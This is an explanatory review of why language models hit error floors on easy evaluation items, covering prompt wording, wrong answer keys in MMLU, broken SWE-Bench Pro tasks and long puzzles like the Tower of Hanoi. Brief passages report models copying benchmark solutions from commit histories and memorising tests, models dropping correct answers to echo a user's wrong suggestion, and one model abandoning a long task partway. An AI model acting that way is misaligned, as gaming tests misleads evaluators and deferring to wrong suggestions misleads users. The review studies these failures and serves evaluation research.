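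One of the tests Pecher and colleagues used is SST-2, in which the model decides whether a sentence about a film is positive or negative. A minimal prompt gives the sentence and ends with "All in all, the film was". The scorer then compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word, although "great" or "dull" would be more natural. An instruction prompt names the task and lists the two options. They used ten prompts of each type on each of seven tests, and ran five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

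On the multiple-choice tests, accuracy varied by 20–30% on average across the minimal prompts and by 2–3% across the instruction prompts. The instructions raised average accuracy by only 3%, so they mainly reduced the variation between prompts. The minimal prompts also included the answer options on these tests, so the instruction itself must have helped.

Minimal prompts may have given such erratic scores because the models typically gave the answer labels probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, so the scorer was choosing between words that the model would almost never have written. Pecher and colleagues describe such choices as more or less random, which is too strong for some cases, since Llama-3.2-3B did well on SST-2 despite low probabilities. But prompts that gave the labels higher probabilities generally gave higher accuracy too, with correlations of 0.76, 0.53 and 0.34 for three Llama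 models. When the models wrote out their replies instead, minimal prompts often scored no better than chance, as expected from prompts that never ask for a label.

Pecher and colleagues tested whether a minimal prompt affects more than the final output by training a separate classifier to predict the right answer from each layer of the model's internal activity. The type of prompt made little difference to the classifier's accuracy on SST-2 or on AG News, where the model sorts short news items by topic. On the multiple-choice tests, its accuracy was about 10% lower with minimal prompts, so some of the damage there occurs before the model produces any output. However, the classifier learned from labelled examples and may have solved part of an easy test itself, so its success does not prove that the model's activity already contained the answer.

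Instructions did not remove all of the variation. Adding two worked examples for each possible answer helped most consistently, especially with models trained to follow instructions. A spread of 2–3 percentage points is still large for anyone studying a floor. If a model fails 1% of the items under a good prompt, an increase of that size could triple or quadruple its error rate.

### Where the instruction stands

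AG News was an exception, because all the models did better on it with minimal prompts than with instruction prompts. Pecher and colleagues suspect that a peculiarity of the dataset is the cause. The prompts they list also differ in order. The instruction prompts put the task and the options before the news text, while the minimal prompts start with the text and end with words such as "Its category is".

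Karmakar and Chatterjee found some evidence that the position of the instruction matters. In the five small models from their ARC-Challenge experiment, moving the instruction ahead of a single-sentence input lowered accuracy on AG News and SST-2 by between 0.061 and 0.471. It had no consistent effect on their two reasoning tests, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options per question. Each model answered the same 500 items from a test under both prompts and always output the most likely next token, so the loss can't be due to different questions or random variation in the replies.

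Karmakar and Chatterjee did not test why position matters. One possible reason is that a reasoning question's lettered options still indicate what kind of answer to give just before the model replies, whereas a sentence from a film review has no such reminder.

The wording may also have affected the results. The paper prints the templates only for the reasoning tests, where the two versions differ in wording as well as position. The baseline prompt ends by asking for only the letter of the correct option, while the reordered prompt omits that request and ends with "Correct answer letter:". If the templates for AG News and SST-2 differ similarly, the experiment measures the combined effect of position and wording.

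It is also unclear whether the loss would remain after re-scoring. Karmakar and Chatterjee report re-scored results only for ARC-Challenge, where their scorer had missed most of the correct answers in replies that included reasoning. If moving the instruction made models reply in full sentences, a scorer that looks for a label at the start of a line could have missed correct answers on AG News and SST-2 as well. Karmakar and Chatterjee released the replies with their code, so others can check.

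The largest effect in Karmakar and Chatterjee's data probably comes from the setup. For ten models, including the original five, they calculated the difference between the best and worst accuracy across the four ordinary prompts. The largest difference was 0.916, on SST-2, for a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy under the worst prompt was therefore at most 0.084, while guessing between two labels should give about 0.5. The output limit on these four prompts was 32 tokens, or a sentence or two, and a model trained to reason before answering could easily reach that limit before it gave a label. This explanation is an inference from the settings, and the paper does not offer it. Running the same prompts with a longer limit would test it.

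The other models did not have this handicap, yet the results of all ten depended more on the prompt in AG News, the simpler task, than in ARC-Challenge. For Qwen-2.5-3B, the difference between the best and worst prompts was 0.610 on AG News and 0.054 on ARC-Challenge. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to the prompt. On the five tests, the correlation between a model's size and its variation across prompts ranged from −0.24 to 0.47, and none was statistically significant. With only ten models, all under 8 billion parameters, a moderate effect of size could have gone unnoticed.

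### Earlier mistakes in the conversation

The text around a question can also contain a wrong answer to it. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted such answers in two ways. In one, the user asks a question and adds a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the correct answer is [wrong answer]." In the other, the prompt contains a made-up conversation in which the model has already given the same wrong answer one or more times, and the user keeps repeating the question without commenting on the mistake. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers picked one of the incorrect options at random.

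They tested three small models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, other academic subjects and social situations. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | No mistake | 1 earlier mistake | 2 | 3 | 5 | User's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2 | 24.2 | 21.8 | 18.8 | 15.7 | 21.2 |
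| Qwen3-4B | 65.1 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 52.3 | 49.3 | 50.0 |

The first mistake lowered accuracy the most, but accuracy kept falling as the mistake was repeated. The effect also appeared on easy questions. On ARC, which here combined ARC-Challenge with an easier set, Qwen3-4B had an error rate of 3.0% with a clean prompt, 4.8% after five earlier mistakes and 7.7% after a user's wrong suggestion. For Qwen2.5-3B, the user's suggestion raised the error rate from 8.6% to 28.4%.

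Many of the new errors repeated the inserted answer. Nam and colleagues checked this in seven small models on GPQA Diamond, where a wrong choice would match the inserted one about a third of the time by chance. After two earlier mistakes, between 45% and 87% of wrong choices matched it, depending on the model. After ten, more than 75% did in every model.

Gemma-2-2B scored 13.6% on GPQA Diamond even when the prompt contained no mistake to copy, although guessing should give 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that the scorer failed to parse some of the replies, as in the cases of misread answers. The losses reported for this model may therefore include scoring failures as well as copied answers.

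Larger models were also affected, but to very different degrees. Each model attempted 43 problems about the geometry of shapes 50 times, with these accuracies in percent:

| Model | No mistake | 2 earlier mistakes | User's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |

Nam and colleagues summarise these results as average relative drops of 37% and 39%. For two earlier mistakes, the drops range from 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64% for GPT-4.1. They also report large relative drops in coding, but they chose coding problems that each model had already failed once, so those results don't show how models perform on easy items.

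The made-up conversations may also do harm through the style of their replies. Each earlier reply in the geometry prompts gave only an answer, with no working. A model that copied this style would answer without reasoning and could make more mistakes even if it ignored the wrong number. Testing an earlier conversation with bare but correct answers to other problems would help separate the two effects. Copying the style cannot be the whole explanation, because the user's suggestion did about as much harm on average without giving the model any replies to copy.

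It is less clear whether a model is safe on questions it normally gets right. Nam and colleagues conclude that being able to solve a problem initially offers little protection, because a model's accuracy on a problem with a clean prompt was only weakly correlated with its accuracy after a mistake. The correlation was weak for GPT-4.1 and in many of the small models' results, but it was between 0.52 and 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these two models were still more likely to solve the problems they usually got right.

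Further training can test whether the small models had lost the ability to answer. Nam and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on ARC questions with wrong answers inserted into the prompts. Its accuracy on ARC with a user's wrong suggestion rose from 71.6% to 91.5%, about its original score on clean prompts. The same method without the inserted wrong answers lowered the score to 14.4%, so practice on ARC questions was not enough. The improvement did not carry over to MMLU-Pro, where the trained model scored 16.9% with a wrong suggestion, compared with 45.1% on clean prompts before training.

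An evaluation harness that allows retries, as Bean and colleagues recommend, can accidentally put a wrong answer into the prompt. If the retry happens in the same conversation, the failed answer stays in the context and may bias the next attempt towards it. Retrying in a new conversation avoids this.

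## Wrong answer keys and missing requirements in MMLU and SWE-Bench Pro

Rewording the prompt cannot remove an error floor caused by flawed test items. One MMLU question asks which of four options is a biotic factor that could affect population growth, and the official answer is the destruction of the ozone layer. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) explains that biotic factors are living ones, so the right choice is a sudden reduction in animal food. A model that picks this choice will be marked wrong under every prompt template and output limit, even if the scorer applies the answer key perfectly.

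In a table of results, errors caused by wrong answer keys or missing requirements look just like those caused by a bad prompt, because strong models' error rates level off in both cases. The evaluator can correct a wrong answer key and re-score the stored replies, but if the item leaves out something the solver needs, someone has to add it and run the models again.

### Wrong keys in MMLU

In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for wrong answer keys in MMLU. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same option and the key listed a different one. The key was wrong on 63 of the 69, and the other six remain unresolved.

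One disputed question is about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The official answer is that both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the textbook view, since the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63 questions. One of the remaining two had no fully correct option, and for the other, the experts chose an option that matched neither the answer key nor the models' answer.

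The 63 wrong keys among the 5,406 questions imply a floor of at least 1.2%. The true floor is higher, because checking only the questions where the models unanimously disagree with the key misses many errors. Human experts had re-checked part of MMLU to produce a corrected version called MMLU-Redux, which covered 85 of the wrong keys in Yue and Vance's comparison. Only 34 of those 85 were among the 69 disputes. Adding the other 51 to the 63 gives 114 wrong keys, or 2.1% of the questions.

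Even that leaves out wrong keys in the part the experts had not checked, where Yue and Vance confirmed 29. If unanimity revealed only 40% of the errors there too, there would be about 72, and the floor for the whole set would be close to 3%. This is a rough extrapolation, since the quality of the keys varies greatly between subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced MMLU-Redux, found errors in 57% of the virology questions it sampled and estimated a rate of 6.49% for all of MMLU.

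The 6.49% is not a floor either, since it includes unclear questions that a good model may still answer as the key does. A model can also match a plainly wrong key because the key was in its training data, which *Are We Done with MMLU?* mentions as a possible explanation for such matches. A model that has memorised the test can therefore score higher than one that answers the questions correctly.

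### Agreement between models as a detector

When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is suspect, because a question usually has one right answer and several wrong ones. If 12 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that they would all choose the same option other than the key's is about one in 5.6 million. This would almost never happen in 5,406 questions, but it happened 69 times. The models must therefore have something in common, and the obvious explanation is that they know the right answer.

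But the models could also share a mistake. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) reports that errors are highly correlated, even between models from different families. In one experiment, the researchers showed models random strings of characters and made them choose between answers, none of which was right. Different models' choices still had correlations as high as 0.35. Using models from three companies is a better check than using 12 from one company, but it doesn't make their errors independent.

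*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) treats agreement on an answer that differs from the key as a reason to review the question, not as evidence that the key is wrong. The paper reports checking three suspect GPQA Diamond questions by hand and finding independent support for a wrong key in only one.

An audit of medical exam questions in *From Small to Large* (2026) suggests that when many models give the same wrong answer, the question or its key is often flawed. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, saw the question, the options and the key, but none of the tested models' answers. On 94 questions, all 12 tested models had failed and at least eight had given the same answer. The auditor's objection to the question or its key held up for 59 of these (63%), compared with 60 (13%) of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed with one another. Most of those 60 questions were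 ambiguous, and only four had a wrong key.

Removing all 125 questions with a confirmed objection raised every model's accuracy by two to three percentage points but hardly changed their ranking. The auditor is also a language model and may make the same mistakes as the models it was checking. Clinicians still need to review the flagged questions.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, re-checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. On a 25-question high-school exam, two questions had wrong answer keys, enough to create an error floor of 8%. Other questions with scores near zero were difficult, needed an image, or referred to a question missing from the prompt.

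This method can also miss wrong keys. If the person who wrote the key made a common mistake, the models may make it too, and their answers will match the key. Requiring unanimity makes misses more likely, because a single model that has memorised or guessed the keyed answer is enough to keep a question off the list.

A looser rule finds more errors but takes more work, as when Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question that at least one model had failed. Stanford AI Lab describes another signal. Models that do better on a test overall should also do better on each question, so a question is suspect if they do worse on it. This could reveal some wrong keys on questions where the models' results differ, but it can't help with the 69 disputes, where every model got the same result.

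Human review can also introduce errors. Vendrow and colleagues compared their corrections with MMLU-Redux on 100 mathematics questions that both had checked. The two agreed on 99. On the other, an expert had accidentally replaced a correct key with a wrong one.

### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

Programming benchmarks use tests instead of an answer key. Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Each task describes a change from the history of a real software project, and the model has to write the code for it. The code passes if it satisfies the new tests for that change and doesn't break anything that worked before.

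In February 2026, OpenAI reported serious faults in SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). It withdrew that recommendation in July. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

In the audit, an automatic filter first examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times inside the project's code, where they could run the tests and check whether nearby code clarified an unclear instruction. A researcher then made the final decision. This review marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

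In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task. They judged it from the description, tests and reference solution before reading the filter's analysis. They marked 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken. Their fault labels overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, and they more often found several faults in one task. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures omit any broken tasks among them.

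OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds:

| Fault | Effect on the score | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The tests insist on a detail of the code that the description doesn't mention | Working solutions fail | Loosen the tests |
| The description leaves out a requirement that the tests check | Reasonable solutions fail | State the requirement |
| The description points to the wrong behaviour | Solutions that follow it fail | Correct the description |
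| The tests check too little of the requested change | Incomplete solutions pass | Add tests |

The first two are easy to confuse. Suppose the description asks for a function that saves a table as a text file. If the tests check for an internal helper function called "format_row", a correct solution will fail when its helper has another name. This test is faulty, since users of the program would never notice the difference. But if the tests expect "N/A" in every empty cell, a solution that leaves those cells blank does not behave as intended. The test may be reasonable, but the description left out the requirement.

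The Terminal-Bench task that asked for a script without saying where to save it had this kind of missing requirement, and one more sentence in the prompt would have fixed it. Missing requirements are therefore the closest of the four faults to an artifact of the prompt setup, although each omission affects one item and not the template shared by all of them. OpenAI now also describes them as a fault in the prompt, calling them "underspecified prompts" where it used to call them "wide tests".

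### Why 30% broken does not mean a 30% floor

Models can pass some of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks marked as broken. If all of them were impossible, no model could pass more than about 70% of the benchmark, but the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, the best model passed 587 tasks and failed 144. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agent review marked as broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers marked.

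Some of these passes are easy to explain, because tests that check too little make a task easier. This was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Without those tasks, about 170 broken tasks remain by the agent review's count and 180 by the engineers', and their faults should make good solutions fail. The best model failed only 144 tasks in total, so it must have passed at least 26 of these broken tasks by the first count and 36 by the second.

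A model can pass such a task by luck, for example by choosing the name that the tests look for, especially if the project follows a consistent naming style. A fault may also affect only some reasonable solutions.

A model may also pass because it saw the project's later code during training and reproduces the unstated detail from memory. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI noted "evidence of memorization" beside its SWE-Bench Pro score for GPT-5.5, and that Anthropic reported that its checks for memorisation had flagged some problems. In other cases the answer was available during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

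The same thing can happen with ordinary questions. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* quotes an item from a commonsense test that asks what Kramer's self-referential book might be about. The options include a counter, a coffee table and a bedside table. Nothing in the question favours the coffee table, but a model that has learned about the television comedy *Seinfeld* will choose it, and other models will sometimes pick it by chance.

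If *b* is the share of tasks with a fault that can make good solutions fail, and *p* is the share of those that a model passes anyway, then the floor is

*b*(1 − *p*)

If *b* is 25% and *p* is 40%, the floor is 15%. For the best model in OpenAI's audit, the floor can't be above 19.7%, the model's total error rate. The floor differs between models because *p* depends on what a model has seen and how closely it follows the project's habits. This variation complicates any estimate that relies on failed tasks, including estimates of how long a task models can complete.

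Comparing a model's results on broken and sound tasks would give *p* directly. But OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra notes, so outsiders cannot make the comparison. Ganhotra wants leaderboards to report a second score on the cleaner part of a benchmark.

### What remains after cleaning

Faulty items don't account for every error on easy questions. Vendrow and colleagues tried to build "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score is possible, from samples of 15 existing ones. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that a new key couldn't fix. For example, the official answer to a SVAMP question about how many bags of cookies someone had was 2, although the number given in the question was 14. They removed a GSM8K question because it had ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty later.

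On SingleEq, the simple arithmetic collection, the floor almost disappeared. After 9 of the 109 questions were removed, 22 of the 24 model versions made no errors on the remaining 100. On GSM8K, where cleaning removed only about half of the errors, all 24 failed at least one of the 274 remaining questions. The best two, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, failed one each (0.4%), while Mistral Small failed 19 (6.9%).

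Some of these failures followed a pattern. One problem asks how many buses a school needs if it has 67 classrooms of 66 students and each bus has 6 seats. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 by 6 and got 737. It then reasoned that a fraction of a bus is impossible and rounded up to 738. When Vendrow and colleagues generated similar problems whose answer was a prime number, the model made this mistake 20% of the time.

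The team checked all the remaining errors by hand, so the answer key and the scorer are unlikely to have caused them. But cleaning the questions does not test the prompt, and some of the errors might disappear if the prompt were worded differently.

The results are also from early 2025, and findings about language models go out of date quickly. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which Owen Queen and James Zou re-tested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most had become much weaker or no longer held.

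Newer models still fail some easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The tasks come in families of four similar prompts. The team kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original prompt without help. They then discarded 115 of the 251 remaining families because of ambiguity, wrong answer keys or other faults. Each model attempted every prompt six times, and the team used the results to calculate how often a model would fail a prompt once, fail it four times in a row, or answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each.

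| Model | Fails a single attempt | Fails four attempts in a row | Gets all 16 attempts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.2% | 2.1% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% | 18.6% |

Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fall on prompts that it fails every time. Broken prompts would produce the same pattern, and under Anthropic's rule of thumb these prompts would be the first to suspect. Kelly and colleagues therefore had Claude Fable 5.2 examine the failures of all 18 models, and it judged only 3% of the wrong answers to be possibly correct or defensible. Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the tested models, so its judgment is not fully independent, but the team had also audited the prompts by hand.

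One of the audited prompts shows the risk of relying on agreement alone. It is a spatial reasoning task whose answer the team had found unambiguous, yet 15 of the 18 models failed it, in 78 of 108 attempts. The models failed the other three prompts in the family only 11 times in total.

The setup caused few of the failures. Of the 5,823 failed attempts, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals, 2% ran into the output limit, and five failed because of harness errors. Of the wrong answers, 73% came from misreading an image, for instance by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction.

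These error rates are probably higher than the models' rates on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of a group of earlier models had failed. On the original prompts in the final set, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, and the reviewers attributed every mistake to human error.

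## Long arithmetic, the Tower of Hanoi and river-crossing puzzles

Some tasks are easy at every step but so long that models rarely finish them without a mistake. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested several competitors' models on puzzles of this kind in *The Illusion of Thinking*. Accuracy was high on small puzzles, declined as the puzzles grew, and then fell to nearly zero. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned to solve problems in a general way. Critics replied that the models had run out of room to write their answers, and that some of the puzzles had no solution.

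An error rate that climbs to 100% raises the same question as an apparent floor, which is whether the model or the setup causes the errors. It is also relevant to floors because, if mistakes accumulate with task length, the way they accumulate determines how many to expect on short tasks.

The Tower of Hanoi, the best known of the four puzzles, has three pegs and a stack of *n* disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 127 for seven, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, and in Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks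 of lettered blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens per reply. The team ran each puzzle size 25 times per model. A simulator replayed the moves, and a single illegal move made the whole reply wrong.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. According to *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM, Apple's chart shows Claude below 80% at seven disks and almost never right at eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and almost none of the nine-disk ones. The models failed much sooner in the other puzzles, at 24 moves in Checker Jumping and 11 in River Crossing. They also began to write less reasoning near the point of collapse, although most of their replies were far below the length limit.

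### Whether the models ran out of room

A reply to Apple appeared within days. Opus and Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that a solution to the larger Hanoi puzzles would not fit into the output limit. (Opus is the AI model Claude Opus.) They assumed about five tokens per move and a total that grows with the square of the number of moves:

*T* ≈ 5(2ⁿ − 1)² + *C*

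Here *T* is the length of the reply in tokens and *C* is a constant. By their count, the 64,000-token limit left room for a solution with at most seven or eight disks, which is where the models failed.

The square is a mistake. It would be right if the model had to repeat the full list of moves at every move, but Apple's prompt asked for the full list only in the final answer and with each solution the model considered. The formula also doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it, since seven disks would need 5 × 127², or about 80,600 tokens, so the limit would be six disks.

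A single list grows in proportion to the number of moves. At a generous ten tokens per move, eight disks need 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. Twelve disks need about 41,000, which fits, but a model that wrote the list in its reasoning and again in its answer would exceed the limit. The objection therefore applies to twelve disks or more, but not to eight. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than twelve disks. Lawsen corrected the count in a revised version of the comment, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen had meant the original as a joke and described it as full of errors.

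The position of the first mistake is better evidence of whether an output limit caused the failure than the length of the solution is. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move typically came within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves with ten disks, and around move 40 or 50 with eight. A model that hits an output limit produces a correct list that stops too soon, but these lists went wrong near the beginning.

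A model might still stop early on purpose. Opus and Lawsen quote a reply from another user's test that broke off with "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Apple's simulator would mark such a reply wrong, since the disks never reach the third peg. Because the model has declined to finish a tedious list, an evaluator testing whether it can solve the puzzle should count such replies separately. Stopping early doesn't explain illegal moves either.

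A more serious alternative is that the models made rare errors at a constant rate, and longer puzzles gave them more chances to make one. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets all *T* steps right with probability *pᵀ*. Opus and Lawsen give the example of a 10,000-token reply, which has a 37% chance of being perfect if accuracy per token is 99.99%, but less than a 0.005% chance if it is 99.9%.

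DeepSeek-R1's results are roughly what a constant error rate per move would produce. A success rate of 18.2% over 255 moves corresponds to one error in about 150 moves. At that rate it would solve about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, so 25 attempts could easily include no successes, which would look like a sudden collapse even though the error rate per move had not changed.

Claude's results don't fit this explanation. The eight-disk solution is about twice as long as the seven-disk one, so a model that solves 80% of seven-disk puzzles should solve about 64% of eight-disk ones, but Claude solved almost none. The first 127 moves of the eight-disk solution are also a seven-disk puzzle, because the solver has to move seven disks out of the way before the largest can move. Claude could usually complete those moves when they were the whole task, but in the eight-disk puzzle it typically went wrong by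 move 50, so something about the larger puzzle made even the early moves less reliable.

The randomness in how models pick tokens is not the cause. When Shojaee and colleagues turned this randomness off for DeepSeek-R1 by setting the temperature to zero, the model failed slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine.

Apple's most discussed control put a solution method in the prompt. For the Tower of Hanoi, this was the standard recursive procedure, which moves the smaller disks aside, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out the method rather than finding it. The same control in Checker Jumping is weaker evidence, because the supplied procedure is a search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, and following it by hand can take far more steps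 than the solution.

Opus and Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. They ran too few trials for firm statistics, but the result is not surprising, since the program is a standard programming exercise. It shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out move by move, which is what Apple's test measured.

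### River crossings with no solution

In Apple's River Crossing puzzle, *N* actors and their *N* agents share a boat that holds *k* people. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle can be solved for up to three pairs with a boat that holds two people, up to five pairs with a boat that holds three, and any number of pairs with a boat that holds four or more.

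Apple's river-crossing puzzles used a boat that held two people for up to three pairs and three people for more than three pairs. Opus and Lawsen correctly point out that a three-person boat makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs, so the error rate on those puzzles had to be 100%. They also say that models were penalised for recognising that the puzzles had no solution, but they quote no reply in which a model did so. A scorer that accepts only a legal list of moves gives zero both to a model that says the puzzle is impossible and to one that invents a solution.

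In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues keep only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They explain that larger puzzles need a bigger boat, which changes the structure of the problem, but they do not say outright that the original larger puzzles were impossible. They also point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings. The impossible puzzles made the right-hand end of the chart look worse, but the early failures remain after those puzzles are removed.

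The paper's appendix includes an example of such a failure, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to take two actor-agent pairs across the river in a two-person boat. It rejected a legal position by treating an actor's agent as missing, though the agent was on the same bank. It then accepted as legal a crossing that left the first actor with the second actor's agent. The puzzle was solvable, and the output limit did not cause the failure.

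Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only puzzles that have a solution and tried each one ten times. The model had little trouble with a boat for two, where the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with a boat for three when there were four pairs, and especially when there were five.

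The success with 100 pairs is not very impressive, because a boat with four seats makes planning unnecessary. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone across in 197 crossings. Each actor always travels with their own agent, so the rule is never broken. Five pairs with three seats need far fewer crossings, but almost every move leads to a forbidden position. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a chart that plots results against it can show a collapse or recovery caused by the choice of boat.

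The follow-up also contains a slip. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues first show that puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three have no solution, but later say that these puzzles are easier than the one with five pairs because they have more solutions.

### Solving the Tower of Hanoi in stages

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested the output limit directly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position of the disks and asked for only the next few moves, then started a new request from the resulting position, so no single reply had to be long. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more.

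This makes it unlikely that the output limit caused the failures, either directly or by leading the model to give up when it expected a long answer. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues go further and attribute the failures to the structure of the larger puzzles. Their experiment can't distinguish that from accumulated errors, because the model still had to make all 255 moves correctly. If a puzzle took 50 requests and the model got each one right 95% of the time, it would solve the puzzle in about 8% of its attempts.

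Splitting the task also made each request harder in one respect, because a model that sees only a position halfway through must work out which part of the plan comes next, instead of following the plan from start to finish. A second version of the experiment suggests that this added difficulty matters. Two copies of the model took turns, each working out the position from the other's latest moves, and they began to struggle at only four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

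Other ways of splitting a task may work better. *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long algorithmic tasks and puzzles, presents splitting as necessary for stable execution and attributes many failures to mistakes in carrying out a plan.

### How small errors could add up

Several explanations of these failures assume that small errors build up. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests nine puzzles, again describes a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, and attributes it to compounding local errors. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) turn the idea into a formula that predicts how fast accuracy should fall.

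The explanation starts from attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. To add two long numbers, a language model needs only two digits and a carry at each step, and should ignore everything else. In practice it gives the irrelevant tokens a little weight. Each one adds a small error, and a longer task contains more irrelevant tokens.

The model's internal result is a vector, a list of numbers, and the model outputs the token whose own vector lies closest to it. A small total error does no harm because the closest token is still the right one. Once the error passes a threshold, another token is closer and the model writes a wrong digit.

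To make this exact, Raju and Netrapalli consider the largest error that occurs while the model writes its answer. They assume that it can point in *q* independent directions. Its size in each direction follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of σ*c*, where *c* is the length of the task. The answer is wrong if the total length of the error exceeds a threshold τ. The probability *A* of a completely correct answer is then

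*A* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

The symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *c* | Length of the task, such as the number of digits, list entries or moves |
| *r* | Noise rate, equal to *q*σ²/τ², which is larger when errors are large compared with the threshold |
| *q* | Number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong |
| γ(*s*, *y*) | Lower incomplete gamma function, the integral of *t*^(*s*−1)*e*^(−*t*) from 0 to *y* |
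| Γ(*s*) | Gamma function, the same integral from 0 to infinity |

The γ here is unrelated to the guess rate of the psychometric function. Only *r* and *q* have to be estimated from data, and both depend on the model and the prompt.

The formula is simplest when *q* = 2. Γ(1) is then 1 and γ(1, *y*) is 1 − *e*^(−*y*), so the error rate is

1 − *A* = exp(−1/(*rc*²))

With *r* = 0.001, the error rate is about 0.005% at *c* = 10, 8% at *c* = 20 and 33% at *c* = 30. The table compares these rates with those produced by independent slips at a constant 0.43% per step, a value chosen to match the error rate at *c* = 20.

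| Length *c* | Error rate with a threshold | Error rate with independent slips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | practically zero | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 30 | 33% | 12% |
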